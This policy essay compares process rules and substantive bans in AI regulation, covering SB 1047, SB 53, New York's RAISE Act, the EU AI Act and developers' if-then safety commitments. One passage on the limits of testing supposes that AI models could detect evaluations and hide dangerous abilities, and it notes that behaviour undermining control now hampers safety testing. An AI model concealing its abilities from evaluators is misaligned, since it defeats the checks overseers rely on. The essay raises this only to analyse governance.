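SB 1047 contained both a process rule, which would have required developers to write a safety plan, and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Someone could reasonably have wanted more evidence for the ban than for the planning requirement, but the governor had to accept or reject them together.

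Some evidence supports the claim that developers avoid writing things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later help someone sue them. They propose requiring every developer to document its risks and letting courts compare rival firms' documents, so that a developer with unusually poor precautions would stand out. This might improve precautions, but lawyers might also write the documents to reveal as little as possible. Even a document written in good faith can be wrong, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was.

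Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for "evidence-seeking" policy. One is for governments to set up institutes to study AI risks. Another is for developers to register their most capable systems, including any they use only internally. Eight more objectives are for developers to document:

- what a system is for and basic facts about it, such as its size;
- their own assessments of its risks;
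- assessments by independent outsiders;
- their plans for reducing the risks;
- what they learn by monitoring the system after release;
- their security measures;
- the computing power they use;
- any procedures they have for shutting the system down.

Authorities would see all of this, and the public would see an edited version. The remaining objectives are to compare documents in court, label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents.

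They then checked how many of the 15 each of seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in whole or part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

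Canada, Britain and the United States had met only one objective, the research institute. China, the EU and South Korea already required some form of registration, so the rule "developers must register AI systems above a certain size" had some precedent. No jurisdiction let courts compare documents in the way Casper and colleagues wanted. The table counts rules rather than measuring their effects, so a government could score well even if nobody read the reports it collected.

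### Do process rules cost little?

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their list would burden developers. They say that process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. But they give no cost figures, and a promise that a company can interpret for itself is easier to keep than a legal duty.

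Experience in finance suggests that officials can badly underestimate these costs. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made public companies assess and document their financial controls every year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission expected this to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. But in a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, a trade group, 217 companies said they had spent an average of nearly $4.4 million in the first year, including those fees. These companies could easily afford it because their revenues averaged about $5 billion, but a company with revenues of $20 million could not have.

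The claim that process rules cost little is therefore plausible for the few companies that train the largest AI models, but much less so for a start-up. A rule can exempt start-ups by setting a threshold for computing power or revenue, but then Newsom's objection that small models may be dangerous too applies again. Casper and colleagues admit that computing power is a poor measure of risk, but they think it may be the only practical one until governments can test AI systems well. They also argue that a misplaced threshold does little harm in a process rule, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is a good defence of a simple register, but it works less well for the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems. Those duties are mostly process rules too, and the EU had to postpone them for lack of technical standards.

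Whether the paperwork is worth its cost also depends on what officials learn from it. In the pesticide example, where most of the damage could not be repaired, getting the answer before the government decided was worth £2.4 million. A reporting rule with only a one in four chance of providing that answer would be worth £0.6 million, so it would be wasteful if it cost more than that.

Another objection is that process rules lead to overreach, since officials may later use the information these rules produce to justify stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the stricter rules would then be based on evidence, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. This reply is convincing if officials are as ready to drop a rule as to add one. Saccharin's warning label lasted 23 years, which gives some reason to doubt that they are.

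### How far the two sides agree

By the summer of 2025 the two sides had moved much closer together. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of scholars to advise the state, and they published the California report in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and comparisons with past cases as evidence, as well as observed harms. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. But physicists can base that prediction on a well-tested theory, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. Models and simulations of AI may therefore be weak evidence.

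They also describe what had changed since the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. These changes added evidence for the dangers the bill was meant to address, but also gave more reason to doubt its way of choosing which models to cover.

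In July the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement and three others published a longer argument in the journal *Science*. Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* that governments can speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it does not stop them from acting. The 20 authors asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. Much of this is also on Casper and colleagues' list.

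They still disagree about how suspicious to be of calls for more evidence, and about what would justify a substantive rule. Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for old problems, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. Governments therefore have to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before language models.

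Casper and colleagues worry that demanding proof of marginal risk will become a reason to do nothing. But they don't say how much evidence would justify banning a model's release, and neither do the 20 authors.

### If-then commitments

One way around this disagreement is to settle in advance what evidence would trigger what response. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. For example, if tests show that a model could help novices build biological weapons, the developer will tighten security and restrict access. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on what to do if it does. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs also had this form, but the company never said what evidence would count.

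At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. If-then commitments are a key part of these frameworks, and some are strict as written. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards were good enough, and Meta would stop development altogether.

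But the developers themselves decide what counts as critical. xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public tests, while other companies describe the dangerous ability in words, which leaves more room for judgement. Unlike regulators in aviation or nuclear power, AI developers typically don't state what probability of serious harm they would accept. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

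Even a well-chosen trigger can fail if the tests miss the dangerous ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 new models have the ability, and that the tests catch 14 of these with no false alarms. Then 86 models pass, of which 6, or about 7 percent, are dangerous. If models can detect the tests and hide the ability, the tests might catch only 6. Then 94 models pass, of which 14 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

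The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that AI capabilities and behaviour that undermine control are now a major challenge for safety testing in practice (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). A developer can allow for unreliable tests by taking the promised safety measure whenever it cannot rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But if tests become so poor that nobody can ever rule out danger, the commitment's condition is always met, and the commitment becomes a rule that developers must always take the measure.

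Competition may also lead a company to abandon a commitment. A company loses most by stopping when a rival is close behind, and a pause by one developer does less good if the others carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That is a defensible judgement about what a lone pause would achieve, but it removes the promise when competitive pressure is greatest.

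Companies sometimes stop training, as OpenAI did when it paused its largest planned run in August 2026. But OpenAI decided for itself when to start again, and others can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw whenever it becomes expensive to keep.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

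SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. It has no equivalent of the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models or its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. It does make voluntary commitments more binding, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. They may still weaken a framework, for example by withdrawing a promise to pause, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

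New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. According to the October 2026 WXXI News report *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, developers must register from November 2026 and the Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 belongs with these process rules. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that legislators there were considering published safety protocols and yearly outside audits. Requiring an audit is stronger than requiring publication because someone other than the developer checks the claims.

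These laws improve the position of the United States, which had met only one objective in Casper and colleagues' comparison, but only at the state level. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that it was too early to say how SB 53 and similar laws would affect developers' practices or the risks. That uncertainty is a reason for caution on both sides. Supporters of process rules predict that the rules will produce useful evidence at little cost, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

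The EU has gone furthest in combining process rules with substantive ones. Since August 2025, its process rules have required developers of general-purpose models to document and test them, among other things. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test a model itself. If necessary, it can take the substantive step of ordering the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

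The EU's AI Act also sets a standard of evidence. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about harm on a European scale. This requires evidence about that particular model, which the Commission might not be able to get without the process rules. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model has already hurt anyone or explain how the model works.
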